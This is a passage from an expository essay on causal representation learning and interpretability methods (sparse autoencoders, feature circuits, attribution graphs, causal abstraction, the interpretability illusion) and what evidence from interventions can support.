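A recovered variable can still be mixed with one of its parents if that parent also directly causes all of the variable's effects, because any influence of the variable could then have come from the parent. Squires and colleagues prove that when the hidden equations are linear, soft interventions can reveal at most which variables are ancestors of which, not which are direct parents.

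These theorems make strong assumptions. The mixing must be one-to-one, with at least as many measurements as hidden variables. Each experiment must target only one hidden variable, and every hidden variable must be targeted at least once. Each hidden variable must also have its own noise, so that every combination of their values can occur.

### How soft interventions can recover the arrows

Two real effects can cancel each other and mislead causal discovery. When the variables are hidden, a badly chosen mixture of them can also cancel an effect. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with B = A + noise and two experiments, one that adds 1 to A and one that adds 1 to B. Shifting A moves B by the same amount, so B − A doesn't change. The data therefore also fit a model with B − A and B as its variables, in which B − A, the target of the second experiment, influences B, the target of the first.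 This reverses the original arrow, so the data can't determine its direction. Adding a steering vector of fixed strength is a shift of this kind.

Nonlinear equations make this harder. If B = A² + noise and an experiment increases the variance of A, the average of B rises, and adding a multiple of A to B cannot hide the change. Zhang and colleagues assume that no such mixture hides an intervention's effect on its target or on the variables it reaches most directly. When f is a suitable polynomial, passive data determine U up to a linear transformation. The researcher can then look for a weighted sum of the measurements that changes in only one experiment. That sum must be a variable without parents, and repeating the search shows which variables are ancestors of which.

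Finding the direct arrows also requires assuming that no arrow disappears when a variable is replaced by a mixture of variables. For example, suppose A influences B, and C depends on (A + B)² plus noise, so the graph has an arrow A → C. If A + B replaces B as the second variable, C depends on that variable alone and the arrow A → C disappears. Under this assumption, soft interventions recover the complete graph and the target of every experiment.

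They still do not recover the hidden variables one by one, because one can always redefine B as A + B. But the recovered model can predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on cells in which biologists had activated one of 105 genes, then used it to predict the effects of activating 112 pairs of genes. The predictions had an average R² of 0.98 over all genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that responded most. For some pairs, however, the model predicted the wrong group of cells.

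### Does the theory fit a language model?

A drug in a biology experiment acts on a hidden variable even if no one knows f, but a researcher editing a language model's activations must already know a concept's direction to change only that concept.

Suppose an activation has two dimensions and stores concept P along (1, 0) and concept Q along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.6, 0.8) raises Q by 1 and leaves P unchanged. If the researcher wrongly believes that Q lies along (0, 1) and adds that vector instead, Q rises by 1.25 and P falls by 0.75. The intervention was meant to change one hidden variable but changed two, which breaks the assumption that each experiment has a single target. Patching a whole attention head usually changes more than two variables.

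For linear models, Squires and colleagues have a way to check the assumption that each experiment intervenes on only one hidden variable. Such an intervention changes the inverse of the covariance matrix by a matrix of rank 1 or 2, so a higher rank means that the experiment had several targets.

We can change a concept without knowing its direction by editing the prompt. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which name occurs twice, along with everything the model computes from that fact. Because the edit leaves the equations inside the network unchanged, we can use it to study concepts that come straight from the text, but not to separate a computed concept from its causes.

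Prompt pairs can still help to find directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. The method recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if the pairs vary enough. For example, it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

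Two other assumptions fit language models poorly. The first is that each hidden variable has its own noise, whereas the prompt determines every concept in a network. The second is that there are at least as many measurements as hidden variables, whereas superposition means there are fewer. When there are fewer and the mixing is linear, *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) proves that one hard intervention per hidden variable is not enough if the analyst uses only covariances. It is enough if the variables are non-Gaussian and the analyst uses more detailed statistics.

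### Features and feature circuits

In practice, most researchers look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active the feature is on the current input. The term b is the same for all inputs, and ε is the error, the part the autoencoder does not reproduce.

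*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses these features as the variables of a circuit. It estimates each feature's effect on the output with integrated gradients, keeps those whose effect exceeds a threshold, and selects the arrows in a similar way. The error terms are also variables, so the graph accounts for the whole activation.

They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". In Pythia-70M, about 100 variables explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 variables and 50,000 neurons. Human raters also found the features in Pythia easier to interpret than neurons. In sentences with a relative clause, such as "The girls that the teacher sees", both models had features that detect whether the subject is plural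 and others that detect where the clause ends.

The comparison makes the features look better than they should, because a single error term is a whole vector that can carry many concepts. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms, the model's performance collapsed. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, since early features respond to specific words and the test sentences used different ones. The small circuits that they interpreted by hand, with 86 variables in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each kept only 21% of the behaviour.

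It is also unclear whether these features are the variables the model uses. Autoencoders learn from passive data, and Joshi and colleagues note that several different dictionaries can be about equally sparse and accurate. Shi, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's variables. Testing a feature's causal role requires intervening on it.

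### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) take this approach further in *Circuit Tracing*. They train sparse features to replace the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they copy the attention weights and rescaling factors from the original model and add error terms, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output. With these fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features' activations, and the strength of each arrow is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by its weight. The result is an attribution graph for that one prompt.

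The arrows describe the replacement model, which may compute its answer differently from the original. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The team therefore checks its graphs by steering features in the original model. In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the model gives "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph includes features for Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This result is good evidence that the Texas features influence the answer, but it tests only a few of the graph's arrows. The team reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

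Fixing the attention weights also hides part of the computation. On the IOI task, an attribution graph would show information moving from "Mary" to the output, without showing that the S-Inhibition heads had turned attention away from "John".

### Testing an algorithm against the network

A researcher can also start with a proposed algorithm and look for its variables in the network. This is the approach of causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop. For the IOI task, the algorithm might have one intermediate variable, the position of the repeated name, and output the name in the other position. The test has four steps:

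1. Choose a part of the network's activations to represent the variable.
2. Take two prompts with different values of the variable. In the Mary-and-John prompt, the repeated name comes second. In a version with Alice and Bob where Alice gives the drink, it comes first.
3. Work out what the algorithm would output for the Mary-and-John prompt if the variable had its value from the other prompt. Here the answer changes from "Mary" to "John".
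4. Patch the chosen part of the network in the same way and check whether the network's answer also changes to "John".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations in which patching a few directions has the predicted effect. The algorithm supplies the graph in advance, so the method tests a proposed graph instead of discovering one.

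### A direction that only seems to carry the answer

A high score can mislead even when the search considers only single directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a patch can create an effect that the component never has on ordinary prompts.

Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, c and d. c encodes the position of the repeated name, but no later component uses it. d could change the model's answer, but it is 0 on every prompt in the task. The activation (c, d) is (1, 0) on the donor prompt and (−1, 0) on the current one.

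| What the researcher patches | Activation afterwards | Change in d |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| c | (1, 0) | 0 |
| d | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch affects the output. It takes the difference between the prompts from c and transfers some of it to d, activating what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. Distributed alignment search looks for directions with this effect, so it can find the diagonal and lead researchers to conclude that the component carries the position.

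MLPs have many dimensions in which this illusion can arise. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation don't affect anything later. On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP that appeared to encode position, although that MLP contributes very little to the circuit. They also found a direction for position that passed further tests of its role in the computation, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. A similar effect may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not seem to store it.

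A large effect from patching a direction is a warning sign if patching the whole component has no effect. The sign is not conclusive, because the component could contain two parts whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely, since almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, and they attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is about whether the arithmetic in the table shows that an explanation is wrong, and how often the problem arises, not about the arithmetic itself.

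### When the map can be anything

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but a model might encode a concept in a more complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. In one experiment, they achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task with language models that couldn't do the task because their weights were random.

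The reason is that an activation usually contains enough information to identify the prompt. A sufficiently flexible map can use that information to calculate the position of the repeated name itself and output the result as the network's variable. To carry out a patch, the map outputs an activation that leads to the required answer, so the test attributes the map's calculation to the network.

In causal representation learning, two hard interventions per hidden variable were enough for recovery even with general mixing. Those interventions act on the true variables, so they provide independent evidence about the mixing function f. In causal abstraction, however, the researcher's map defines both the variable and what counts as intervening on it. A wrong map therefore also defines the wrong interventions, and their results can agree perfectly with the map.

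Sutter and colleagues accept that allowing only simple maps makes the test informative, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that models encode concepts simply, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to trade for accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) emphasise generalisation and prediction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Testing a map on new prompts is sensible, because one that had only memorised its training prompts should fail. But a map that calculates the answer itself could also generalise, so researchers should run the same search on a randomly initialised network as a control.

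### What interventions can support

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. They sort claims using Pearl's three-level hierarchy, illustrated here with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Example of a supported claim | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
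| Association | An activation predicts whether the model will refuse | The model computes its refusal there |
| Intervention | Changing the activation changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this particular prompt, a certain change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

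On this view, patching and ablation establish average effects on a chosen measure over a set of prompts. They do not show that a circuit is unique, or that a steering vector corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

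They also place necessity at the counterfactual level and describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about heads and MLPs, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a head ablated. The difficulty is real for concepts, because the answer depends on which direction the researcher identifies with the concept.

Neel Nanda and others argue that interpretability methods should be judged by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. But they agree that the precision required depends on the purpose. A classifier that separates two kinds of prompt works equally well on any invertible linear mixture of the concepts. Steering may need only the group of directions that a family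 of related concepts shares. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering the individual variable, which the theory guarantees in general only when hard interventions have acted on the true variables.
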